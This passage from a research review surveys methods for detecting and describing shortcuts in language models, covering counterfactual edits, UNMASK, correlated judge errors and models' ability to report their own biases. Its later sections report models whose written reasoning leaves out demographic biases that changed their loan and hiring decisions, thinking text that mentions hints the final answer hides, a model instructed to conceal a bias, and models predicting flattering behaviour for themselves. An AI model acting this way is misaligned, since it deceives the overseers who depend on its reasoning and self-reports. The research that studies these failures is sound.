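The ranges cover two sources of images and, for objects, four classifiers. The comparison method, Bias-to-Text, captions misclassified images and extracts common keywords from the captions. Guessing from the task description scores higher in the table than looking at errors, but the methods also differ in that Bias-to-Text doesn't ask a language model to interpret the captions. The scores also depend on matching free-form descriptions to a fixed list of annotations, so a method can lose credit for finding a real bias that no annotator recorded, or for describing a recorded bias in unusual words.

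For objects, when the method that starts from the task description found an annotated bias, it got the direction wrong about as often as right. Guimard and colleagues attribute these errors largely to noise in the retrieved images. If so, even a good proposal from a language model is of little use until someone tests it on suitable examples.

A describing model that knows only the task will tend to propose features that people commonly associate with that task. It has no way to find a quirk of one dataset, such as the word "honestly" that Zhou, Tang and colleagues planted in comments labelled by emotion. A model that saw the comments might notice the word, and counting words by label would reveal it immediately.

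### A sentence or a test

Two descriptions of the same shortcut can make very different claims. "Lexical overlap" sounds like a single feature, but *UNMASK* ended up with three versions of it for MNLI:

| Test for overlap | Entailment pairs that meet it | Share of pairs meeting it that are entailment |
|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 88.5% | 39% |
| Shared words are over 50% of the shorter sentence's length | 38.7% | 54% |
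| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words in the pair | 26.2% | 56% |

Ravuru and Srivastava measured these shares on data with equal numbers of each label, so a feature unrelated to the label would score about 33% in the last column. The first test covers most entailment pairs but predicts the label only slightly better than chance. The third is a better predictor but applies to far fewer pairs. A description that only mentions "lexical overlap" doesn't specify which of these features a model responds to.

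The form "X is not related to Y" also omits the direction of the shortcut. In Chatbot, the target model seems to prefer longer responses. In the Focus subset of RewardBench2, another preference dataset, Ravuru and Srivastava found that responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected. "Length is not related to quality" would fit both cases. That may be enough for an instruction in a prompt, but it predicts less about the model's behaviour than "the model prefers the longer response".

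A line of code specifies the threshold, and running it on thousands of examples takes almost no compute. Asking a language model whether a description applies to each example is less reliable. Ravuru and Srivastava wrote ten artificial features whose presence a program could determine exactly, then asked three models to detect them. Qwen3-32B's answers matched the program's 93.9% of the time, but only 84.8% of the time when a feature combined two conditions or included a negation. Gemini Flash Lite's answers matched 58.2% of the time on those harder features. Newer models would probably do better, but running one on every example would still take more compute than running code.

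The code may not do what its description says, so *UNMASK* includes a repair stage. The program runs each expression on the examples it was based on, and Qwen3-32B then judges whether the description, code and results agree. If they don't, GPT-4o rewrites the code, for up to two rounds, and a final check discards any expression that Python cannot parse. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing near-duplicates left 395, the repair stage left 301, and merging patterns that pick out nearly the same examples left 172. Statistical tests and a ranking then reduced these to ten, a number the researchers had chosen in advance.

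The repair stage missed some mistakes in the expressions that Ravuru and Srivastava print. One expression, described as "contradictory absolutes" in both sentences, is true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the other contains no absolute term. The test for negation splits a sentence at its spaces, so it misses "nothing" when a full stop follows it. One expression for film reviews should require "favorite" together with a negation, but it matches the letters "no" anywhere in the text, so "know" and "another" count as negations.

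These mistakes make the tests less accurate, but the tests are still useful. The overlooked "nothing", for example, probably affects few pairs. The mistakes are also easy to find, because anyone can read the code and try it on an example. A description like "a confident tone" is harder to check, because two careful readers could disagree about many responses and have no way to settle who is right.

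This precision narrows the range of possible descriptions. In another part of RewardBench2, which covers following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that they cannot tell whether the data contain no surface cue or only cues that their expressions can't capture. A sensible compromise would be to describe the general idea in a sentence and write code for whatever part of it a program can measure.

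### Looking for counterexamples

Several different descriptions often fit the same handful of examples. People tend to settle on one explanation and then look for evidence that supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for this bias with a game based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason.

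The model starts with three numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as 79, 43 and 31. These are all prime, all positive and in descending order, and each of those facts suggests a possible rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess, proposes three new numbers and is told whether they follow the hidden rule. If it guesses that all three must be prime, it can test this with 7, 5 and 3, which fit the guess, or with 8, 6 and 4, which don't. If the hidden rule is only that the numbers must not increase, both sets follow it, but only the second shows that the guess is wrong.

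Jhaveri and colleagues count eleven models, including three Qwen3 models counted twice, with and without written reasoning. Without special instructions, all eleven proposed more tests that fitted their guess than tests that went against it. They found the rule in between 6% and 73% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, did best, and the experiment includes no newer models.

The researchers then gave the model two instructions that help people with this task. The first was to change a property of its last example to the opposite. The second was to work out two complementary rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. According to the abstract, such instructions raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match only the six set-ups with written reasoning. Across all eleven set-ups, the average rose from about 32% to 39%. In the five without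 written reasoning, the first instruction raised the average from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

Confirmation bias is not the only obstacle. The Qwen3 models found the rule more often when they wrote out their reasoning, even though a smaller share of their tests went against their guesses. Better reasoning seems to help even when the models choose worse tests.

Du and colleagues give GPT-4 a fixed set of pairs and tell it to find what they have in common, so it cannot choose tests. The printed Chatbot pair, for instance, leaves open whether the target model prefers the longer response or the second one. A describing model that could ask for more examples might request one where the second response is shorter. If the target model still chose the second response, length alone could not explain the choice. Jhaveri and colleagues did not study descriptions of shortcuts, so it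 is unknown whether their instructions would help here.

Looking only for cases that go against a guess could also be a mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that testing a case that fits a guess can refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Their hidden rules were mostly broad, which favours testing cases that don't fit the guess. The descriptions that GPT-4 wrote are broad too, but the shortcuts behind them may be narrow. For example, a model might prefer longer responses only when they come second. Someone trying to confirm the guess "it prefers longer responses" might well test a pair where the longer response comes first, and the guess would fail.

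## Testing whether the description is true of the model

Suppose one model describes a classifier as predicting "contradiction" whenever the second of two sentences contains "never". Testing this description means checking whether the word is associated with that label in the training data, whether the classifier predicts "contradiction" too often when the word is present, and whether removing the word changes the prediction. *UNMASK* covers all three in that order, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that the three checks often give different answers.

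### An invented example

Imagine a dataset of 10,000 sentence pairs with these counts:

| | Contradiction | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" present | 180 | 120 |
| "Never" absent | 3,153 | 6,547 |

When "never" is present, the odds of a contradiction are 180 to 120, or 1.5. When it is absent, they are 3,153 to 6,547, or about 0.48. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of about 3.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the word and the label are unrelated. For comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava measured an odds ratio of 2.86 for negation words in the second sentence of MNLI pairs.

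Suppose two models are trained on these data. In 120 pairs, "never" is present but the correct label is not "contradiction". The first model wrongly predicts "contradiction" on 36 of them (30%) and the second on 6 (5%). When the word is absent, both models make this mistake on 5% of the pairs that aren't contradictions. The odds ratio is the same for both models because it describes their shared training data, but only the first model shows signs of relying on "never".

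These are only signs, because the 120 pairs might be difficult for another reason. People may tend to write "never" in sentences that nearly contradict the first one, and the model may be responding to the near-contradiction rather than the word. To test this, you could take the contradictory pair "The museum is open every day" and "The museum never opens on Sundays", and change the second sentence to "The museum is closed on Sundays", which keeps the correct label the same. If the model's probability for "contradiction" falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the shift is −0.20. One pair proves little, but a similar average shift over a hundred pairs would be good evidence that the model relies on "never".

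### Testing the data

For MNLI, *UNMASK* had 172 candidate features left after it removed duplicates and faulty code. The program tests each feature against each of the three labels, for a total of 516 tests. It uses Fisher's exact test to calculate a p-value, which is the probability of getting such a lopsided table of counts if the feature and the label were unrelated. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, about 26 of the 516 tests would succeed even if no feature were related to any label.

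*UNMASK* therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features it keeps. The program sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p_(k) ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

It keeps that result and every result with a smaller p-value. In practice this was much stricter than a cutoff of 0.05, since the largest p-value kept was about 0.004. A feature must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and occur in at least five examples.

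The program does all of this on 70% of a sample of 5,000 examples, then repeats the test on the other 30% and drops any feature that fails there. It also drops features found in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, because they may be part of the label's definition, and features that predict the label less than 35% of the time. One feature, having more than two words in common, only just passed both of these filters, yet removing it later produced the largest shift in BERT.

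The surviving features get a score that gives equal weight to the odds ratio, the share of the label's examples that have the feature, and how well the feature predicts the label. The top-scoring feature for MNLI applies when the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no". Its odds ratio was 10.01, but this figure is very imprecise because the published percentages imply that the feature occurred in only about six of the held-out pairs, of which five were contradictions. If the feature were unrelated to the label, at least five of six pairs would still be contradictions about 2% of the time. The feature had also passed on the larger part of the sample, so the association probably isn't due to chance.

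### Testing the model's predictions

The next test is the comparison from the invented example. For each feature, the program takes the training examples that contain the feature but for which its usual label is wrong. It then checks whether the model predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the feature. The comparison is fair only if both groups exclude examples for which the label is correct. Ravuru and Srivastava define the first group that way but give no formula for the second.

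All ten selected MNLI features passed this test on both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, but the edits later failed to confirm one feature on BERT and four on RoBERTa. A likely reason is that the features overlap. For example, one feature requires "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. Every pair with this feature also has another of the ten, negation in the second sentence, so a model that relies only on negation would appear to rely on both.

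### Editing the feature out

GPT-4o writes the counterfactual edits. It receives a sentence pair, the correct label and the features to remove, and must edit the pair as little as possible while keeping the label correct. The program then runs each feature's line of code to check that the feature is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being told the correct answer, and the edit fails if its label differs from the correct one. GPT-4o can then try again, with its failed attempts and the feedback in its prompt. Writing the edits cost about $7 of the roughly $9.50 spent on a full run.

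For each accepted edit, the researchers compute the shift

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

where "label" is the one that goes with the feature. They count a feature as a shortcut if the average shift is a drop of more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. They trained each model three times, and the verdicts were the same every time.

| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift in BERT (points) | Confirmed on |
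|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words over 50% of shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
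| Negation in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Is" or similar in first, "no" or "none" in second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in first, "never" or "always" in second | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

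A feature's odds ratio is a poor guide to whether a model relies on it, and so to which shortcuts to fix first. RoBERTa relied on only one of the four features with the highest odds ratios, and the largest shift in BERT came from a feature with an odds ratio of 3.49. The feature with the highest odds ratio was the only one that neither model was shown to rely on.

However, that feature is a weak example. Its average shift in BERT, −7.4 points, is larger than the shifts for two features that passed. The feature failed because only 27 pairs were available, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured. Every pair with this feature also has a negation in the second sentence. BERT does rely on that negation, and GPT-4o was told to remove both. "Not confirmed" is therefore a better verdict than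 the paper's "not exploited".

The difference between the two models is better evidence. BERT and RoBERTa received the same edited pairs, but RoBERTa's shifts were below 3 points for three features that BERT relied on. RoBERTa's average shift was close to zero for the feature with "no" or "none" in the second sentence, which is odd for a model that relies on negation. It may respond to some negation words, such as "not", but not others, in which case "negation" would be too broad a description of its shortcut.

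### How an edit can mislead

GPT-4o edits pairs in which the feature and the correct label agree, such as contradictions that contain a negation. If an edit accidentally weakens the contradiction, the model's probability for "contradiction" will fall even if the model understands the text perfectly, which makes the model appear to rely on the feature more than it does.

Ravuru and Srivastava had a reviewer check 50 accepted MNLI edits, and in five of them the correct label had arguably changed. Most of these cases were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model's probability dropped by 60 points each time, the average shift would be −6 points even if the model used no shortcut. That is close to the smallest effects found in BERT. But changed labels should also have shifted the probabilities of RoBERTa, the more accurate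 model, and on some of the same pairs they barely moved. Faulty labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Other edits leave some negation in place. In one published example, the second sentence says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The program accepted the edit as free of negation because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". A model that responds to negation in general would still respond to the edited sentence, so the shift would understate its reliance on negation.

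This edit also removed four features at once, as was normal when several were present. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the shift measures the effect of the whole edit and can't be divided among the features. They treat it as an upper limit on what each feature contributes, although a partly successful edit like this one could make that limit too low. The paper doesn't report how many edits were rejected. If GPT-4o could only reword the simpler sentences, the results might not apply to more complex ones.

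Rewriting can also change features it was not meant to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score the responses of other models during training. The researchers took film reviews and added typos to 30% of the words in those that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch whether it began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, as if starting with a vowel had lowered its score by two points.

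Their solution is to rewrite twice. For a review that has the feature, they compare

R(rewritten to remove the feature, then to restore it) − R(rewritten to remove the feature)

where R is the score. Both versions have now been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos, and the review above scored −5.6 in both. Across the dataset, the comparison with the original text showed a growing false effect as the researchers added more typos, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. The method assumes that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of unrequested changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the score independently of the feature.

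*UNMASK* compares the original text with a single edited version, so GPT-4o's style could cause some of the shift in the model's probability. Small edits to one or two sentences would introduce less of that style than rewriting a whole review. Still, it would be useful to have GPT-4o make an edit of similar size that keeps the feature. If that edit also lowered the model's probability, the missing feature would not be the reason.

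Estimates of how often edits go wrong vary by task. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 questions edited by a language model. Only one was incoherent, but a few edits were incomplete and a few changed something else as well. For edited images, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.9%. Even a correct edit can produce an unlikely input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that features tend to occur together, so changing only one can create a combination that the model would rarely receive. The model's answer is then weak evidence of how it behaves on ordinary text.

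### Judges with the same blind spot

Ravuru and Srivastava chose GPT-4o to write the edits and Qwen3-32B to check them because the two models come from different developers. On 1,350 inference examples, Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time. These examples were selected because people disagreed about them, so Qwen3-32B should do better on ordinary pairs.

Choosing models from different developers helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are as informative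 as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. That gives about 3.5 for these ten judges, which matches the paper's figure. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system came out significantly better than another only when the shared errors were ignored.

In *UNMASK*, a weakness shared between models could distort the result in either direction. If GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B both miss the difference between "never" and "rarely", faulty edits are accepted and exaggerate the target model's reliance on the shortcut. But if Qwen3-32B itself relies on word overlap, it would tend to reject correct edits of entailment pairs, because the reduced overlap would lead it to label them as non-entailment. The accepted edits would be the easier ones, on which the target model might also do well, so its reliance would seem smaller than it is. Checking a sample by hand, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, is the best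 protection against both problems, although they used only one reviewer.

### Results on other tasks

On CivilComments, the edits confirmed all ten features on both models, and the shifts were much larger than on MNLI. BERT's average probability for "toxic" fell by 24 to 67 points. Most of the features overlap, since several list racial or religious groups, so the researchers ran a stricter test that removed one feature and kept the others. On BERT, every feature passed except interjections, which had the smallest shift in the main test.

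Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably relevant to the task, caused the largest shift. An edit can show that a model relies on a feature, but not that the feature is spurious.

Film reviews gave the opposite result. The statistical tests selected ten sentiment words or phrases in each of two datasets, IMDB and SST-2, with average odds ratios of about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava had enough examples to test eight of them on IMDB and five on SST-2, and confirmed none. The average shifts were 0.67 and 0.26 points. They present this as the correct outcome because words like "superb" are part of what the task measures, not spurious.

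That explanation doesn't quite work. If such words are relevant, a good model should use them, and removing them should lower its confidence, as removing insults did on CivilComments. The shifts were more likely small because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so a review without "superb" usually contains plenty of other praise. SST-2 sentences average only 19 words, but GPT-4o may have expressed the same opinion in different words when editing them. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words, but not that the test can tell relevant features from spurious ones.

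Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to RewardBench2, a set of responses that people had preferred or rejected, but stopped after the statistical tests. They had no target model, so the results describe only the data. Some of the features may well be relevant. When a prompt asks for personal information, a response with a refusal phrase is far more likely to be the preferred one (odds ratio 161), and refusing may be the right thing to do. Another feature, the presence of Harry Potter house names, had an odds ratio of 3.6. It passed the test on held-out data because those examples came from the same source and had the same quirk, so this test protects against chance but not against peculiarities of the dataset.

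The method in *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for how one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, had scored 50 pairs of responses. It then filtered these explanations with counterfactual tests, which left six potential shortcuts.

### Why better scores are weak evidence

The main evidence for causal-guided active learning is that models scored higher when their prompts included its descriptions. This shows that the prompts were useful, but it is much weaker evidence that the descriptions were true. An instruction can also help by making the task clearer or leading the model to read more carefully, regardless of which feature it mentions.

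In Du and colleagues' own results on HANS, Llama-2-13B-chat's score rose more when it was shown examples it had missed, with no description, than when it was given the descriptions. Those examples may have conveyed the same shortcut without naming it, or they may have helped in some other way, and we can't tell which from the score.

Ravuru and Srivastava provide a clearer case, though they changed BERT's training rather than its prompt. They picked the ten single words most strongly associated with a label in MNLI and trained BERT to rely on them less. Each of these features was only the presence of one word in one sentence, so none could express word overlap. Yet accuracy on the HANS word-overlap pairs where the answer is no rose from 9.5% to 40.1%. BERT's scores on these pairs vary a lot between training runs, and the 40.1% comes from a single run, so the exact gain is uncertain. Even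 so, a large improvement on a test for the overlap rule does not prove that anyone correctly identified the rule.

A real shortcut can also have too small an effect on overall accuracy to detect. In the invented example, the first model makes 36 mistakes on the 120 pairs where "never" misleads, compared with the 6 you would expect without the shortcut. Removing the shortcut would correct about 30 of 10,000 answers, raising accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. Rewording the prompt could easily change accuracy by more.

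The evidence from prompts would be much stronger if researchers also compared the description with an instruction of the same form that names an irrelevant feature, such as "The number of commas is not related to the answer". They could also check which examples improve. If the description is true, most of the gain should come from examples where the named feature points to the wrong answer. The shift after an edit should also be smaller when the description is in the prompt.

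### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a method should find in a real model. Ravuru and Srivastava partly avoided this problem by choosing BERT and RoBERTa, whose shortcuts on MNLI earlier researchers had studied. A more direct solution is to plant a shortcut and check whether the method finds it. *DISCO* (2024) inserted decoy patterns into the training data of text classifiers, left the test data clean, and counted the method as successful if it identified the decoys.

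Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, compared their method's findings with biases that earlier researchers had found by hand. Their method looks for features that influence a target model's yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview a job applicant, but that the model doesn't cite in its reasoning. A language model reads 30 inputs and proposes features, without seeing the target model's answers. For each feature, it then writes two versions of each of many other inputs, one emphasising the feature and one playing it down. Another model discards features whose edits also change something else.

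The researchers then count the inputs on which the two versions lead to different decisions. McNemar's test checks whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Because both versions are edited, the rewriting itself affects the results less than it does in *UNMASK*. The method also uses far more data, with 766 to 2,500 inputs available for each feature.

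The method rediscovered biases linked to gender, race, religion and ethnicity, and found others that the earlier work had not covered, such as one linked to fluency in Spanish. Rediscovering known biases is weaker evidence than recovering a planted shortcut, for two reasons. The language model that proposes features may have learned from its training data that such decisions often show gender or racial bias, and the earlier work doesn't list every bias, so we can't count how many the method missed.

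A planted test should also include cases where there is nothing to find. The experiment with typos did this, since the correct answer was always zero. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) reports a small example with images. Its method altered photographs until a smile detector's classification changed, and measured how much the output of a separate arched-eyebrow detector changed. The relative change was 0.01 for the ordinary smile detector and 0.97 for a version the researchers had deliberately combined with the eyebrow detector.

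Success with planted shortcuts may not carry over to natural ones. In earlier studies, tools that read a model's internal activations had helped investigators uncover behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three such tools on unexpected behaviours that occurred naturally. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter each behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools than when it read only the conversation. The study tested only tools that read activations, and methods that edit inputs may transfer better.

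One of the natural behaviours shows how editing can work without a known right answer. In 26 of 30 responses explaining a program that calls `randomNum(10, 2)`, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers the function returns. The function's two parameters were named `max` and `min`, but the code doesn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigating model renamed them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Further edits showed that other names suggesting a range also triggered the error.

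Karvonen and colleagues still don't treat the explanations as established facts, because they expect many of them to be partly wrong or incomplete. They base their evaluation on the individual edits. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the frequency moves by no more than 15; results in between count as neither.

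## Whether a model can state its own shortcuts

Testing a feature with edits can take thousands of examples, and someone has to suspect the feature first. Asking the target model what it relies on would take much less work, but the model could answer in three ways, which call for different abilities. Suppose a model that judges pairs of responses tends to pick the longer one. It might read ten of its own verdicts and report that the longer response won each time. It might predict, without seeing any verdicts, that it would pick longer responses. Or it might explain that length decided one particular verdict.

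Success at one of these tasks doesn't show that the model can do the others. Any competent reader could notice the pattern in the ten verdicts. The model could correctly predict that it prefers long responses just because its training text described language models that way. Explaining a single verdict requires knowing how the model reached it, and neither ability provides that knowledge.

### Recognising a shortcut in examples

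Early work on "self-diagnosis" tested whether language models could recognize problems in a text. Schick and colleagues (2021) asked a model whether a text contained a named problem, such as a threat, and the model did fairly well. In *Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language*, Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) asked more broadly whether a Reddit comment contained any bias. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, answered correctly 42.1% of the time without examples, and its best result with examples was only slightly above chance.

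Models have improved greatly since then, and the 2024 method already used GPT-4 to describe shortcuts in words. But other people wrote the Reddit comments, and a model that can recognise a sexist comment can still rely on gender in its own answers.

A target model might have an advantage when the examples show its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this by giving models a record of how they had behaved in some situations and asking them to predict their behaviour in others. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records. The models also did no better with their own records than with another model's. To describe a shortcut from examples, a researcher should probably use whichever available model does it best, whether or not it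 is the target model.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is an obvious place to look for the cause of that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether this reasoning mentions the features that affect the model's decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. They found those features with their own method, which compares the model's decisions on two edited versions of each input.

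The researchers call a feature an unstated bias if it has a significant effect on the model's decisions and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of *flips*, the inputs whose two versions lead to different decisions. They test significance with McNemar's test, which considers only flips. Because they test 30 to 190 features per model, they divide the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of features, so the p-value has to be below about 0.001. GPT-5-mini reads the model's reasoning to check whether it cites the feature. Merely repeating a detail from the application doesn't count.

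The researchers tested seven models from 2025 and found 52 unstated biases, which changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities.

When judging loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from a majority religion with the same finances. It cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision flipped. In one published pair, the two applications differ by a single sentence about religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the stated grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts.

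The 12.4% figure may understate how candid the model was, because religion didn't necessarily cause every flip. The researchers sampled one response to each version, with some randomness, so a borderline application could flip by chance. The paper doesn't estimate how often this happened, but its p-value and its count of 2,500 applications imply about 350 flips, roughly 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 the majority religion. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, religion caused only about 90 of the 350, or 26%. A model that cited religion every time it mattered, and never otherwise, would therefore fall below the 30% limit.

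The same model's bias on ethnicity is stronger evidence. The bias raised approvals by 6.0 points, and by the same calculation about 60% of the flips were due to ethnicity, yet the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of them. In one published pair of applications, the applicant is a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application listed him as Caucasian, the model found the income implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. It treated the same income as a strength and approved the loan when the application listed him as African American.

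Only 35 of the 52 biases (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which seems to conflict with the strict p-values. The intervals are probably too wide, because the researchers used a method meant for two unrelated samples, but both versions come from the same applications. The exact sizes of the biases are still uncertain. For religion, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points.

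The models did state many other factors, such as an applicant's international experience. Arcuschin and colleagues say many of these were significant influences, which they excluded because the models had discussed them. The claim that these factors were significant has weak support, because the procedure drops frequently cited features before testing whether they affect decisions.

Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models, citing one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of these mentions were denials, such as a note that an applicant's heritage was irrelevant to the loan. The researchers count a denial as citing the feature, so a model could be influenced by race, deny it, and still be classed as transparent.

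To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain features and either hide or mention this bias. The method detected 85% of the hidden biases and excluded all the openly stated ones. They also compared QwQ-32B, which has extra training in reasoning, with a similar model that lacks it. Both had the same number of unstated biases on the loan task, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce unstated biases.

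### Reading the reasoning more closely

Some models write "thinking" text, which users may not see, before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint in the prompt had influenced such a model. The thinking text mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer did so in only about 33%. A researcher who reads only the answer will therefore miss most of what the model wrote about the hint. However, the study found these mentions by searching for keywords, which cannot show that the model gave the hint as its reason.

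*Lie to Me* (2026) found that some model families acknowledged hints far more often than others, and that models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. A hint is a conspicuous piece of text, so models may be even less likely to mention a diffuse feature, such as the number of words two sentences share.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends written reasoning by arguing that it can reflect a hint without naming it. In one example, a model reached the hinted answer by reinterpreting an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear. The janitor's application is similar, since ethnicity seems to affect how the model interprets his income. But a reader would have to compare the reasoning with and without that feature to notice its influence, because either version alone reads like an ordinary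 argument about income and fraud.

### Describing behaviour learned in fine-tuning

The most encouraging results for self-report come from models that researchers have deliberately changed. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models could then describe themselves fairly accurately as risk-seeking or risk-averse, even though the prompts contained no clues about the new tendencies.

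In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can also report *how much* each feature affects their choices. They invented 100 characters, each making one type of decision. For example, a character named Macbeth chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100 and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The weights never appeared in the training data.

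The researchers then inferred from new choices which weights the models were using, and separately asked the models to report them. The reported weights correlated with the inferred ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. Training the models to report the weights of half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

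Other work supports the general finding. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to behave harmfully and then trained it to behave well again. The model rated itself more harmful during the harmful stage than before or after. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to a model's weights can produce such self-descriptions, and that the internal representations involved are specific to each domain.

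These experiments differ from discovering a shortcut, because Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the five attributes and asked only for their weights. With a real shortcut, identifying the feature is usually the hard part. A closer test would be to fine-tune a model on data with a planted spurious feature, then ask it an open question about what influences its answers.

### Predicting behaviour without a record

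Evidence that models have special access to information about themselves goes back at least to *Looking Inward* (2024), which found that, after training, models predicted properties of their own hypothetical answers better than other models trained on the same data could. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could do this by working out its answer internally and reading off the property, which would not require access to the reasons for that answer.

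Blandfort and Pawar tested a broader kind of prediction in September 2026, using twelve models and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user disagrees. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, with separate columns for the two sets most relevant to shortcuts.

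| Basis of the prediction | All nine sets | Demographic bias | Giving in to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
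| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general. When a model was given the exact test questions, its predictions about itself fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Most of what looks like self-knowledge here is probably general knowledge about AI systems. The result is especially informative for demographic bias, where models differ a lot from one another and self-knowledge could therefore have improved the predictions.

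Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Given only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to disagreement, whatever the subject.

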